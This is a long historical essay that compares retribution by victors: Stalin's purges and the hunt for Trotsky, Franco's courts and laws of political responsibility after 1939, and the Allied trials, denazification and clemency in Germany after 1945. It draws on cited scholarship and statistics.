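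Suppose a group of officers would have a 10 per cent chance of success if it rebelled today, and expects a 30 per cent chance next year. If the ruler dismisses some of them now and this cuts next year's chance to 20 per cent, the rest still do better by waiting. He can keep dismissing officers until next year's chance falls to 10 per cent, when waiting is no longer better than rebelling. In Sudduth's notation, a purge of size *c* cuts the later chance from *p₂* to *p₂*/(1 + *c*), and the officers tolerate it as long as *c* is no larger than *p₂*/*p₁* − 1, where *p₁* is today's chance. If the officers are strong now and expect to weaken, the ruler leaves them alone.

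Sudduth tested this on 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Rulers who had taken power in a coup purged the military most in their first few years, when their success had just shown how much support they had. Rulers in general purged more, and purged higher ranks, when the estimated risk of a coup was low for their country.

According to Souvarine, most of the Politburo opposed Stalin over the peasants in the spring of 1928, and he could rely only on Molotov. He avoided an open fight and reassured Bukharin's side in speeches until he had a majority, then destroyed them politically. An attack on a weakened rival is therefore weak evidence that a ruler wants revenge, because a coldly calculating ruler would attack at the same moment.

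The model fits the later years less well. It concerns rivals with troops, and Trotsky had none after 1925. Sudduth also excludes large-scale killing, because only a ruler who has already secured his power can organise it. Strategy can explain Trotsky's murder in Mexico only if Stalin thought he might come back. That was less absurd than it now seems, since Lenin had been an exile in Switzerland with a small party until the First World War brought down the tsar, and he was ruling Russia eight months later. In 1939 Stalin expected another war, which could have given Trotsky a similar chance.

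Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, which draws on data about 16 dictatorships from 1922 to 2020, found that rulers most often imprison the people they purge. Prison stops a fallen rival from plotting revenge, whereas exile may not. On this view, Stalin made a mistake when he deported Trotsky in 1929 and corrected it by having him murdered. Goldring and Matthews, in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that rulers who seize power in a coup gain by purging those who helped them, since these people have shown they are willing to overthrow a government. Most of the leading defendants in the Moscow trials had helped overthrow one in 1917.

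Even the humiliating confessions had a use. In 1928, before Stalin put any of his rivals through such a trial, prosecutors tried about fifty engineers and officials on charges of sabotaging the coal industry, and the accused seemed eager to prove their own guilt. Souvarine thought the trial was meant to frighten educated people in state jobs and shift the blame for economic failures.

### The case that it was revenge

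Writers on Stalin often quote him as saying that the greatest pleasure is to choose a victim, plan the blow carefully, take revenge and then go to bed, and that there is "nothing sweeter in the world". Accounts differ on when he said it. Maclean's, in *On pleasure*, reprints the version in Simon Sebag Montefiore's *Young Stalin*, which sets it at a drunken supper in Siberian exile in 1915, after Kamenev had asked everyone to name their greatest pleasure. In a better-known version, Stalin says it to Kamenev and the secret police chief Felix Dzerzhinsky in the summer of 1923. WIST (2010), a quotations website, labels the remark "attributed" and cites the historian Robert Conquest, who has Stalin say it to a colleague before signing almost 40,000 death warrants.

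The accounts use nearly the same wording but give dates more than twenty years apart, so they are probably retellings of one story. Trotsky said he heard it from Kamenev, who told it after Stalin had turned on him. Both men had reason to repeat the story and perhaps to embellish it, so it is weak evidence, though it may be true.

A remark from November 1937 has a better source, the private diary of Georgi Dimitrov, an ally of Stalin who ran the Communist International from Moscow. Dimitrov wrote soon after the event that Stalin had proposed a toast to the destruction of every enemy of the state's unity, along with the enemy's whole family. The toast confirms that Stalin meant to punish relatives, though he justified this by the safety of the state and not by what anyone deserved.

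Stalin's treatment of people who could no longer hurt him is stronger evidence than either remark. Sergei Sedov had no following, his value as a hostage ended when the police killed him, and they kept the execution secret. His case shows all three signs of retribution, but officials were also killing "Trotskyists" in large numbers that autumn, so Sergei may have been killed because of his surname and a quota, without a new decision by Stalin. That explanation fits the men who had recanted less well, because Stalin followed their cases closely. He lost an able manager by having Pyatakov killed and a willing propagandist by having Bukharin killed.

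If Stalin believed even part of what the defendants confessed, he may not have separated strategy from revenge himself. He would have seen a traitor as both a danger and someone who deserved to die. Strategy is enough to explain Trotsky's murder and explains much of the rest, but revenge better explains what happened to the people who had submitted to Stalin or had never opposed him.

### Rulers who pursue critics abroad today

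Stalin's agents needed more than a year to reach Trotsky. Governments now often get help from the country where the exile lives. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) gives the latest count by Freedom House, an American monitoring group: 126 physical attacks, arrests, deportations and similar acts against people abroad in 2025, and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. Of the 126 acts in 2025, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations. Freedom House says the cases took place in 107 host countries and are probably a small fraction of the total. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* counts 51 such governments in the State Department's reports for 2024.

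Interpol, which circulates requests for arrests between police forces, makes pursuit easier still. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan say that 45 people review more than 10,000 of its wanted notices a year. After Interpol tightened its checks on Russia, it still approved 90 per cent of Russian requests, and it withdrew about half of the notices that their targets challenged. An American intelligence report cited by the Congressional Research Service found that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. It also predicted that governments would use generative AI against exiles.

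Kizza Besigye's case in Uganda resembles Trotsky's in some ways. Besigye was once President Yoweri Museveni's doctor and later lost four presidential elections to him. In November 2024 he disappeared in Kenya, where he had gone for a book launch, and reappeared in Ugandan custody. The state put him on trial for treason. Kenya's foreign minister admitted six months later that Kenyan officers had helped. Besigye was still a threat despite his defeats because his party was preparing for the 2026 election, so the abduction had a plain political purpose. Museveni has punished him for longer than Stalin pursued Trotsky, but has not killed him.

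The murder of Lim Kimya, a former opposition member of Cambodia's parliament, more closely resembles Trotsky's murder in Mexico. A Thai gunman shot him in Bangkok in January 2025, and a Thai court jailed the gunman for life. Police still want two Cambodians, one of whom has ties to the former prime minister Hun Sen, though that does not prove Hun Sen ordered the killing. Lim Kimya's party had been out of parliament since a court dissolved it in 2017. If the motive was therefore political, the killer's employers were either punishing an old opponent or warning others, but the evidence so far does not show which.

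### When a vendetta ends

The killing of people close to Trotsky continued after his death. In 1941 the NKVD took 154 prisoners from the jail at Oryol into the woods and shot them. One was Trotsky's sister Olga, who had been married to Kamenev. The German army was advancing on the town, and the police may have been killing every political prisoner there. Stalin also had the wife of his secretary, Alexander Poskrebyshev, killed; she was the sister of Trotsky's daughter-in-law. According to Ilic, when Poskrebyshev protested, Stalin offered to find him another wife. Trotsky's widow, Natalia Sedova, whom the police could not easily reach, lived until 1962.

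Stalin's own death in 1953 made far more difference. Molotov's wife came home that year, and by the end of the decade most of the surviving wives were free. Stalin's successors did not want to keep punishing the living, but they were slower to clear the dead, partly because several of them had helped condemn those victims. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to the party in 1956 but still defended the fight against Trotsky's followers. After Mercader left prison in Mexico in 1960, the Soviet state gave him its highest honour. It did not clear Bukharin and Sergei Sedov until 1988.

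## Spain after 1939: punishment by a victor who made no terms

While Stalin went after rivals he knew by name, General Francisco Franco, who won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, made almost anyone who had lived on the losing side liable to punishment. Spain had elected a left-wing coalition, the Popular Front, in February 1936. In July part of the army rebelled, took about half the country and fought the Republican government for almost three years. Ruiz (2005), in *A Spanish Genocide?*, puts executions by Franco's side, the Nationalists, at around 100,000 during the war, and arbitrary killings in the Republican zone at no more than 50,000.

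The war ended on 1 April 1939 without a settlement. Charles II had promised a pardon because he could not go home without one, but Franco had conquered the whole country. His regime offered only an assurance that people without blood on their hands had nothing to fear. Ruiz shows that this was untrue. In a speech at the end of the year, quoted in *La represión* (Arnabat Mata 2013), Franco ruled out "monstrous and suicidal amnesties". Prisoners would have to redeem themselves through work, repentance and penance.

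### Convicting the government's defenders of rebellion

On 28 July 1936 the rebel generals declared martial law over all of Spain, although they held only part of it, and warned that military courts would punish resistance to them as "military rebellion". They claimed that they, not the elected government, were the lawful authority from that month. In December 1938 Ramón Serrano Suñer, Franco's interior minister and brother-in-law, appointed a commission to prove this claim. The commission, which included ten former ministers from right-wing governments, took about two months to find the Republican government "fundamentally and strictly illegitimate". In his 1977 memoirs Serrano Suñer called the result absurd, "justice turned on its head".

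In Barcelona, which fell in January 1939, the first military investigation was into nine Civil Guard officers who had stayed loyal to the Republic. All but one were executed by firing squad. The courts also convicted some of Franco's own supporters. Julián Vidal Torres had worked as a prosecutor in a Republican military court while spying for the Nationalists and sabotaging its work. He helped arrange the surrender of Guadalajara and became its first Nationalist governor. A military court still sentenced him to twelve years because he had served on a "rebel" tribunal.

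The courts used an army code of 1890 that did not fit the new crimes. "Adhesion to the rebellion" carried death or thirty years in prison, and "help to the rebellion" at most twenty. Each court decided for itself whether a defendant had been "united in spirit with the rebels", which made the offence adhesion rather than help. On 3 July 1939 two courts sentenced two people from the same village near Madrid. One gave thirty years to a member of the village's revolutionary committee, while noting his "moderate behaviour". The other gave six years and a day to the leader of the local Communist women's section.

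Defendants usually stood trial in groups and met their lawyer, always an army officer, a few hours beforehand. Arnabat Mata describes hearings that dealt with twenty to forty people in an hour. In the part of Catalonia he studied, the courts convicted about 90 per cent of defendants and sentenced about 15 per cent of those to death.

### The Law of Political Responsibilities

On 9 February 1939, seven weeks before the war ended, Franco signed a second means of punishment, the Law of Political Responsibilities. Its preamble called it "not vindictive, but constructive" (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1939). The law applied to anyone who had helped to "subvert" Spain since 1 October 1934, the month of a left-wing uprising against an elected conservative government, and to anyone who had opposed the Nationalists since July 1936, through acts or "grave passivity".

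The law banned the Popular Front parties, the main trade unions, Catalan and Basque nationalist parties and all Masonic lodges. It listed 17 grounds for punishing individuals, many of them acts that had been lawful at the time. The grounds included belonging to one of the banned parties when the war began, being a candidate or polling agent for the Popular Front in 1936, and staying abroad for more than two months during the war without a good reason. Ordinary union members and children under 14 were exempt. A prominent position in society made the offence worse.

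The *Ley de 9 de febrero de 1939 de Responsabilidades Políticas* allowed three kinds of penalty:

| Penalty | What it involved | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | Loss of public posts and of jobs in state-backed companies, banks and utilities | Six months and a day to 15 years |
| Limits on residence | Expulsion from Spain, removal to its African possessions, confinement to one place or a ban from another | Six months and a day to 15 years |
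| Loss of property | A fixed sum, particular possessions or everything | No time limit |

Every conviction had to include a financial penalty. A rebellion conviction by a military court was enough to bring a second case, which could impose only a financial penalty. In the gravest cases the government could take away a person's nationality. If the accused had died, the tribunal could take the money from the estate, and heirs who had accepted the inheritance without reservation became liable. An heir who had served Franco's cause could ask for an exemption.

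Tribunals of army officers, judges and members of the Falange, the only legal party, used these powers freely. According to *The Francoist Repression in the Catalan Countries* (Mir, 2008), a tribunal prosecuted the three children of Francesc Macià "because of who their father was". Macià, a president of Catalonia, had died in 1933, before the period the law covered. Two of the children paid fines, which they recovered on appeal. A tribunal sentenced Camil Companys, the brother of a later Catalan president, five months after he killed himself in France.

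Mir reports more than 300,000 proceedings by 1944 and about 125,000 verdicts between 1939 and 1941, but also says that 85 per cent of cases were still undecided in September 1941. These figures are inconsistent, because if 125,000 verdicts made up only 15 per cent of cases, there would have been more than 800,000 cases. The 125,000 may be cases opened rather than decided. In Catalonia the tribunals prosecuted over 25,000 people, about one in every 110.

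Historians also differ on when the law ended. The government amended it in 1942 to clear the backlog and repealed it in 1945, but a commission went on settling old cases into the 1960s. Arnabat Mata says the files stayed in force until 1966.

The regime also changed the law retroactively in its own favour. A law published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado in September 1939 declared that certain political acts committed between April 1931 and July 1936 were not crimes.

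### Captured papers and willing neighbours

To enforce these laws, the regime had to find out who had belonged to which party in newly captured towns. In April 1938 it set up an office to collect the papers of hostile parties, organisations and individuals, so that it could find and punish the people named in them. As the army advanced, it seized documents from party branches, unions, cultural centres and libraries and sent them to Salamanca, where officials used them to compile hundreds of thousands of index cards. Arnabat Mata traces the archive partly to advice from the Gestapo, the German secret police, which had a commission in Spain from late 1937. Membership books that had been harmless when they were filled in could now help convict the people listed in them, as old photographs and messages have helped convict people in Belarus since 2020.

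Documents were not enough to prove what someone had done in the war, so the authorities also invited people to denounce their neighbours. The mayor, the priest, the Civil Guard and the local Falange leader had to provide reports, and Mir finds that they agreed on their accounts in advance. In rural Córdoba, defendants sometimes found that their investigator was a relative of the victim. In April 1940 the regime began the Causa General, a nationwide inquiry into crimes in the Republican zone. Historians still use its files, but Herreros and Domenech (2018), in *Pre-war Grievances and Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars*, warn that officials had an interest in exaggerating those crimes.

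### How many people suffered

Ruiz gives about 50,000 executions after the war. The lowest estimate is from Ramón Salas Larrazábal, a general in Franco's army, who claimed in 1977 that there were no more than 22,716. The 50,000 figure rests on local historians' work with cemetery records, death registers and interviews. By 1999 they had studied 24 provinces, slightly under half, so the national total is partly an estimate. Their methods have also lowered some counts, as in the Basque province of Guipúzcoa, where a British vice-consulate reported 4,586 executions by 1945 but recent research suggests 600.

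In 1946 the regime admitted that it had held 280,000 prisoners in November 1940, and Ruiz thinks the true number was probably higher. In October 1940 the director of prisons had given Franco figures that add up to about 234,000, with 106,130 prisoners convicted by military courts, 33,896 with unconfirmed sentences and 94,286 awaiting trial. The rest may have been held for ordinary crimes. Around half a million people also passed through concentration camps, which the army had set up in 1937 to sort captured soldiers. By comparison, the neighbouring dictatorship in Portugal convicted 18,714 people of political offences between 1932 and 1948.

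Many others lost their livelihoods. A law of 10 February 1939 required public employees to prove their loyalty. In Catalonia the authorities banned one teacher in six from the profession for life.

### Where earlier killings led to later ones

The best evidence on where the Nationalists killed comes from Catalonia. The Republicans held most of the region until early 1939, so left-wing militias killed suspected supporters of the rising first, mostly in 1936, and the Nationalists executed people after they arrived. In *Rivalry and Revenge* (2010), Balcells compared these two waves of killing across all 1,062 Catalan municipalities, using counts that two historians had compiled from civil registers, archives and interviews.

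Balcells expected both sides to kill the most people where the 1936 election had been close. In an evenly divided town, a few deaths could change which side was stronger, so local people had a reason to help the killers. She measured closeness as 1 − ((*L* − *R*)/100)², where *L* and *R* are the percentages that voted left and right. This equals 1 for an even split, 0.96 for 60 to 40, and 0 if everyone voted the same way. Her statistical models also allowed for population, union membership, altitude and nearness to the front, the sea and the French border.

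A rise of one standard deviation (0.16) in closeness went with 25 per cent more killings by the left and 17 per cent more by the Nationalists. Nationalist executions depended more on how many people the left had killed. Each extra person killed by the left raised the expected number of Nationalist executions by about 2 per cent and roughly halved the odds that a municipality would have none. Balcells also reports that a rise of one standard deviation in killings by the left raised Nationalist executions by 355 per cent, but that is a rise of 74 killings. The average municipality had 7.5, and one had 2,328.

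A simpler comparison covers 224 municipalities where the election had been very close. The Nationalists executed an average of 0.5 people per municipality in the 143 where the left had killed at most one person, and 6.6 in the 81 where it had killed four or more. Unlike the models, this comparison does not correct for town size, and larger towns would have more killings of both kinds.

Revenge is one explanation, because bereaved families had a reason to denounce people. Balcells adds that people who had helped with the first killings had also shown themselves to be committed enemies, whom a new ruler might want to remove for safety. The data cannot separate these motives. They also cannot separate wartime executions from later ones, because the source does not give dates. The missing dates matter less in Catalonia than they would elsewhere, since the Nationalists had occupied the whole region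 by February 1939. According to Mir, half of their executions there took place that year, including about 1,000 between May and July.

Balcells (2011) found in *Death is in the Air* that Franco's side also bombed Catalan towns more where the left had carried out more executions. Local denunciations cannot explain this, because pilots did not need neighbours to point out victims. Balcells suggests that armed groups retaliate partly to keep their own supporters' loyalty.

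Some of the hatred predated the war. Herreros and Domenech studied about 1,400 sharecroppers, most of them vine growers, whom Catalan landowners had evicted between October 1934 and November 1935. They tested whether those evictions predicted killings in the Republican zone from July to November 1936, excluding Barcelona and the murders of clergy. Their model predicts 1.4 deaths in a village with no evictions and 2.7 in one with twenty. Deaths were also higher where the sharecroppers' union had a branch. Militants killed 28 of 502 landowners who had evicted tenants.

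Together, Herreros and Domenech's work and Balcells's findings suggest that evictions in 1935 led to murders in 1936, which in turn led to executions in 1939. But Herreros and Domenech did not study Franco's punishments, and neither study tests the whole sequence. The link between the evictions and the murders is also weak, since most of the landowners who had evicted tenants survived.

### Why the punishment shrank

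Executions became rarer as military courts replaced unregulated killing. In the city of Seville the Nationalists killed 3,028 people between July 1936 and February 1937, and 137 in the next eight months. Provinces that fell at the end of the war suffered fewer deaths than some that fell at the beginning. Ruiz gives at least 3,113 deaths for Madrid and 9,579 for Córdoba. He attributes the decline to the growth of a central state, but the people most at risk in the later provinces also had time to leave. About 480,000 people crossed into France, and some 300,000 of them later came back.

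The courts then produced more prisoners than the state could hold. In 1939 Spain had 20,000 prison places, and Madrid alone probably had 50,000 prisoners. Granada's 28 military courts worked day and night on about 60,000 cases. In January 1940 Franco's office ordered provincial commissions to review every sentence against a list of 82 kinds of rebellion. The commissions could recommend lower sentences but not higher ones. Of the 17 offences that required death, 13 involved taking part in murder. From 1941, more than half of the death sentences in Ruiz's Madrid records were commuted.

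The reviews were so slow that the poet Miguel Hernández, whose death sentence Franco's government had commuted in 1940, got a further reduction in October 1944, two and a half years after he died in prison. Mass parole emptied the jails faster. It covered sentences of up to 12 years from April 1941, up to 20 from March 1943 and up to 30 from December 1943, except for people convicted of killing. The justice ministry's internal figures show 134,136 releases on parole in those three years. *Las disposiciones sobre atenuación de condenas durante el primer franquismo* (2013) gives higher numbers for the first two years, about 60,000 and more than 45,000, compared with the ministry's 47,234 and 29,353. By February 1952, only 829 people were still in prison for offences in the war.

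The need for labour also kept people alive. By the end of 1937, Franco's army had put 34,143 prisoners of war into work battalions, and after the war convicts could shorten their sentences by working. But a state that wants forced labour has a reason to keep its prisoners, so the need for labour explains the fall in executions better than it explains the releases.

Several historians credit the defeat of Germany and Italy with easing the punishment. Ruiz disagrees because 72.5 per cent of the executions in Madrid took place in 1939 and 1940, when Germany was winning, and parole was well under way before the war turned against it. The Allied victory may have hastened the last steps of this easing. *Indultos y amnistías de 1936 a 1977* (1977), a list of pardons, records an October 1945 pardon for rebellion committed before the end of the civil war. The pardon again excluded killings and cruelty.

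After release, many prisoners could not return to their home towns and had to report to the authorities. Martial law lasted until April 1948 according to Ruiz, or July according to Arnabat Mata. In April 1963 a military court passed the last death sentence for crimes in the war, on the Communist leader Julián Grimau. Offences committed before 1 April 1939 lapsed under a decree of 31 March 1969, according to the Logos press report *Están prescritos todos los delitos anteriores a 1 de abril de 1939*.

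### The dispute over extermination

In May 1936, while planning the rising, General Emilio Mola told his fellow plotters that they would need a period of "exemplary violence" against supporters of the Popular Front. The historian Francisco Espinosa, whom Ruiz quotes, takes this as evidence of a plan of extermination and accuses the regime of genocide. He says the post-war trials only kept up "the appearance of legality". Michael Richards argues that "physical extermination" continued after the war, and warns that blaming the war for the violence hides a programme of terror.

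Ruiz replies that courts carrying out such a plan would have killed far more of their prisoners. In the province of Albacete, about 3 per cent of military sentences led to execution. In a sample of 947 convictions from Madrid, the most common sentence was eight to twelve years. When one court tried all the Republican leaders of a village near Madrid, it condemned only the two it blamed for murdering the local Falange leader, and the authorities later commuted both sentences. Another court acquitted a Socialist union official. Ruiz also notes that Nazi policy grew more radical during the 1930s, whereas the number of executions under Franco fell.

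Ruiz admits that Madrid may not be typical, and other figures are harsher. Mir's national totals of 50,000 post-war executions and 300,000 prison sentences in 1939 and 1940 imply that roughly one punishment in seven was death. Even so, most of the people the courts punished were not executed, and the regime released them within a few years although it could have killed them. "Extermination" is a poor description of what happened after 1939. It fits the summer of 1936 better, when Nationalists in places such as Seville killed thousands of people without trial.

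The word "genocide" is also hard to apply because the 1948 United Nations convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones, and Franco's courts chose their victims mainly for their politics. Arnabat Mata makes a broader claim that is easier to defend, that the regime wanted to eliminate its enemies ideologically as well as physically, and to frighten everyone else. A government can destroy a political movement by jailing its members, banning its parties and dismissing its teachers, without killing most of the people in it.

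### Retribution and the consolidation of power

Much of the record is consistent with Franco punishing his enemies to secure his rule. After the army massacred Republican militiamen at Badajoz in August 1936, its commander, Juan Yagüe, asked an American journalist whether he was supposed to leave them free behind his lines. The purges and residence bans removed people who might have organised opposition, and the preamble to the Law of Political Responsibilities describes the bans on jobs and residence as security measures. The danger was real, since Communist-led guerrillas fought on in the mountains into the early 1950s.

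Money explains some of the strangest cases, such as the prosecution of dead men, whose estates the government wanted. The regime meant the fines to pay for rebuilding the country. Mir argues that the law failed as a source of revenue because most of the accused were poor, and that its main use was to frighten people. These other purposes make the cost of the tribunals weaker evidence of vengeance than it first appears.

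Retribution explains better than security which offences the regime treated as the worst. A ruler who cared only about security would have feared a skilled party organiser more than a labourer who had helped to kill a landowner in the chaos of 1936. The order of January 1940 put the labourer in greater danger, and the later paroles and pardon excluded people convicted of killing. Ordinary courts also punish murder most severely, but these courts were not neutral, since the army had approved many murders by Nationalists.

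The offence of "grave passivity" also points to retribution. People who had done nothing were not much of a threat, but in Franco's eyes they had owed him their help and withheld it. He also justified the punishments as retribution in his New Year speech, saying that the Republic had caused "so much damage" to the country and "such devastation within families". The regime had too few judges and cells to punish everyone as it thought they deserved. It had to release most of its prisoners, and it held longest those it thought deserved the most punishment.

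## Germany after 1945: why the Allies punished less than they had planned

The Allies who defeated Nazi Germany had at least as much power over it as Franco had over Spain. Roosevelt and Churchill had demanded unconditional surrender in January 1943, and by the summer of 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed the whole country, each in its own zone. They also had an enormous grievance, and during the war their leaders talked of shooting thousands of Germans. In their three zones, the western Allies executed several hundred and by 1958 had released almost everyone else they had imprisoned.

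### What the Allies considered

At a dinner in Tehran in November 1943, Stalin told Roosevelt and Churchill that at least 50,000 German officers, and perhaps 100,000, must die. He gave security as the reason, since he expected Germany to start another war within 15 or 20 years. Charles Bohlen, Roosevelt's interpreter, wrote the American record, published as *Bohlen Minutes*. In it, Roosevelt jokingly proposes 49,000 and Churchill objects to the "cold blooded execution of soldiers who had fought for their country". In a fuller version on History News Network, Churchill walked out and Stalin fetched him back, insisting that he had been joking. Bohlen does not mention this, but he thought Stalin was teasing Churchill that evening.

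Churchill's objection did not cover the Nazi leaders. In *Stay the Hand of Vengeance*, Bass reports that the British government preferred to execute between 50 and 100 top war criminals and leaned towards doing so without trial.

Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, went much further. The plan he sent Roosevelt in September 1944 would have given parts of Germany to its neighbours and destroyed its heavy industry. The Allies would have listed the "arch criminals", and soldiers would have shot each one as soon as a general approved the identification. Lesser killers would have received a quick military trial. Morgenthau's staff discussed an army official's suggestion of shooting 2,500 people. Bass compares that with the roughly 3,500 Germans who had stood trial for war crimes by the spring of 1948.

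Morgenthau was motivated by both security and retribution. He wanted to stop "these beasts" from waging war on his grandchildren, but when he proposed deporting as many as 20 million Germans, he added, "They have asked for it." Roosevelt blamed Germans collectively, writing that they had to learn that their entire nation had joined a conspiracy against civilisation. He also had a diplomatic reason to support Morgenthau, according to The New York Review of Books, because a harsh plan would reassure Stalin that the western powers did not mean to rebuild Germany against him.

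Many Americans wanted their enemies dead and had little interest in trials, as the polls that Bass collected show.

| Date | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942 | Hitler | 39% would hang or shoot him, 23% would lock him up, 3% would torture him slowly, 1% would court-martial him |
| December 1944 | Japan after the war | 33% would destroy it as a country, 28% would supervise it, 13% would kill all Japanese people |
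| April 1945 | Germany's economy | 56% would only supervise its industry, 13% would turn it into a farming country |
| June 1945 | Hermann Göring, Hitler's deputy | 67% would kill him, 4% would try him |

People were much more willing to kill a leader than to ruin a nation. Still, about one in eight Americans polled said that all Japanese people should die.

### How trials replaced the firing squads

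Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, led the opposition to Morgenthau. He argued that economic ruin would breed another war, and that even Nazi leaders should hear the charges, answer them and call witnesses. At first he lost. Roosevelt took Morgenthau to meet Churchill in Quebec, where the two leaders agreed to make Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral". On 24 September the New York Times reported that the plan had split the cabinet, and three days later Roosevelt told Stimson that he had never really meant it.

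The newspapers had attacked the proposal to turn Germany into farmland, and Roosevelt also worried that it would make German soldiers fight harder. The newspapers did not know about the proposed executions, which Bass thinks the public would have supported. In October Churchill reported from Moscow that Stalin now opposed executions without trial, and in the spring of 1945 the British government stopped insisting on them.

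The Allies therefore abandoned the harshest proposals before Germany surrendered, when anger had not yet faded and the United States was not yet looking for German help against the Soviet Union. Bass gives most of the credit to the legal principles of men like Stimson. Roosevelt's fear that harshness would get more soldiers killed also mattered. Japan is the clearest example of this. Its government surrendered on the understanding that Emperor Hirohito would keep his throne, and Washington told General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, not to name the emperor as a war criminal.

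The four powers indicted 24 leading Nazis at Nuremberg, along with six organisations that had more than two million members in total, according to the National Archives. One of the men killed himself before the trial and another was unfit to stand trial, so 22 were tried. In October 1946 the judges sentenced 12 men to death, one of them in his absence, sentenced seven to prison and acquitted three. American judges then held 12 more trials at Nuremberg and convicted 142 doctors, judges, generals, industrialists and SS officers. The American army separately prosecuted 1,676 lesser war criminals, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *US Army Trials in Postwar Germany*. Schulmuseum Erlangen estimates that all the Allies together convicted about 50,000 people of Nazi crimes between 1945 and 1949. Stalin had proposed shooting that many people, but most of those convicted went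 to prison.

### Thirteen million forms

The Allies also tried to remove Nazis from public life, a policy they called denazification. The Americans took it furthest. In 1945 they gave people who held or wanted responsible jobs a questionnaire with 131 questions about their past, and dismissed those who had been active Nazis. In March 1946 they handed the work to German tribunals under a new law, which worked as follows:

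1. Every adult filled in a registration form. Anyone who had belonged to the Nazi Party or certain other bodies had a case to answer.
2. A prosecutor proposed one of five groups: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and the exonerated.
3. People who had held listed posts counted as guilty unless they could prove otherwise.
4. The tribunal imposed penalties, which ran from a small fine for followers to ten years in a labour camp, loss of property and a ban on most kinds of work for major offenders.

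More than 13 million people registered in the American zone, and about 3.4 million had a case to answer. Amnesties for the young, the poor and the disabled spared about 2.5 million of them a hearing. The tribunals judged about 950,000 people and classified fewer than 1,700 as major offenders and about 22,000 as offenders. These two most serious categories together made up less than 1% of the people with a case to answer. The tribunals classified just over half of the people they judged as followers, who usually paid a fine.

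The more than 500 tribunals, with about 22,000 staff, could not cope. They depended on evidence from neighbours and colleagues, who wrote so many testimonials that Germans named these "Persil certificates" after a washing powder. The tribunals usually took the simple cases first. By the time they reached many of the more serious offenders in 1948, the American government wanted the programme finished, and men who had waited longest often got off more lightly than followers who had appeared in 1946. The Soviet authorities ended denazification in their own zone at about the same time.

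The new West German state, founded in 1949, pardoned many of its own citizens. One of its parliament's first laws cancelled sentences of up to six months and paroled people serving up to a year. The New Republic's *Amnesty and Amnesia*, a review of the historian Norbert Frei's book on these years, reports that 792,176 people had benefited by January 1951. Many of them had committed ordinary offences in the hungry years after the war. The reviewer counts 20,000 Nazi perpetrators sentenced for "deeds against life" among the beneficiaries. The phrase presumably means murder, but nobody serving more than a year qualified, so courts must have treated these as minor cases.

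A second amnesty, in 1954, covered people who could expect up to three years in prison. Frei estimates that tens of thousands of Nazi criminals escaped punishment through the two laws, according to the London Review of Books' *More Reconciliation than Truth*. A 1951 law restored the jobs or pensions of more than 400,000 civil servants. By the early 1950s so many former Nazi officials had returned to the ministries that the opposition protested. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, replied that it was time to stop "this sniffing out of Nazis".

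### Emptying Landsberg prison

The Allies kept control of the war criminals their own courts had convicted. The Americans held theirs at Landsberg in Bavaria and had hanged 270 there by 1950, according to JTA's *United States Yields Landsberg Prison to Germans*. Heller's *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law* (2011) traces what happened to the rest, especially those convicted in the 12 later Nuremberg trials.

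| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1947 to March 1949 | General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, reviews 11 of the 12 cases | He changes three sentences and confirms 23 of 24 death sentences |
| December 1949 | Prisoners earn five days off their sentences for each month of good conduct | 60 leave before Christmas |
| January 1951 | Clay's civilian successor, John McCloy, reviews 89 sentences | He reduces at least 77 and spares 10 of 15 men from execution |
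| October 1953 to August 1955 | A board of three Americans and two Germans considers 431 prisoners | It recommends parole or a lighter sentence for 347 |
| April 1957 to May 1958 | A new board, with British and French members, relaxes the rules for parole | The last prisoners go free |

German bishops, politicians and veterans had campaigned against the trials since 1948. Their one good argument was that American interrogators had used mock trials, and sometimes force, to get confessions from SS men who had massacred American prisoners at Malmedy in Belgium. The bishops used that case to discredit all the others. Clay resisted most of this pressure and kept confirming sentences during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when he most needed the goodwill of ordinary Germans.

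McCloy faced stronger pressure for clemency after the Korean War began in June 1950, as the western powers soon decided that they wanted a German army. Two of Adenauer's military advisers, the former generals Adolf Heusinger and Hans Speidel, warned that "Germany as an armed ally against the East was an illusion" if the Landsberg prisoners hanged. McCloy freed Speidel's brother Wilhelm, although a tribunal had found him responsible for more than 1,000 illegal executions in Greece. He also freed the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp and returned his property. He let five executions go ahead in June 1951, despite death threats and a petition with more than 600,000 signatures.

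McCloy denied that rearmament had influenced him, arguing that his advisory board had reported before anyone raised the question. Heller rejects this because the board reported only two weeks before the Allies met in New York to agree on rearming Germany, when the war in Korea was already under way. McCloy's decisions support Heller only in part. The board had already recommended most of the leniency. McCloy did spare three condemned men whom the board would have let hang, which fits Heller's view, but he gave 10 and 15 years to two other condemned officers whom the board had wanted to free immediately.

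Much of that leniency came from the way the board worked. It read the judgments, hardly looked at the trial evidence, and heard from the defence lawyers but never from the prosecutors. It also tried to make sentences for similar crimes equal, but had no power to raise any. Courts had been lenient with the directors of two other industrial firms, so the board could only make the sentences equal by reducing those of Krupp's directors. Franco's review commissions of 1940 could also only lower sentences. Reviews with this limit make punishment milder even if nobody involved has become more forgiving.

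By 1953 the American government treated the prisoners as a political problem and wanted to release them quickly and quietly. One American on the last board, Senator Robert Upton, resigned in 1956 because he thought the board was a "device" for emptying the prison. His successor, Spencer Phenix, calculated that under the existing rules the board would have to continue until the six men serving life died, or until 1985, and saw no advantage to the United States in that. On 9 May 1958 Adolf Ott, Ernst Biberstein and Martin Sandberger were released from Landsberg. They had been officers in the mobile squads that shot Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, and a court had sentenced all three to death.

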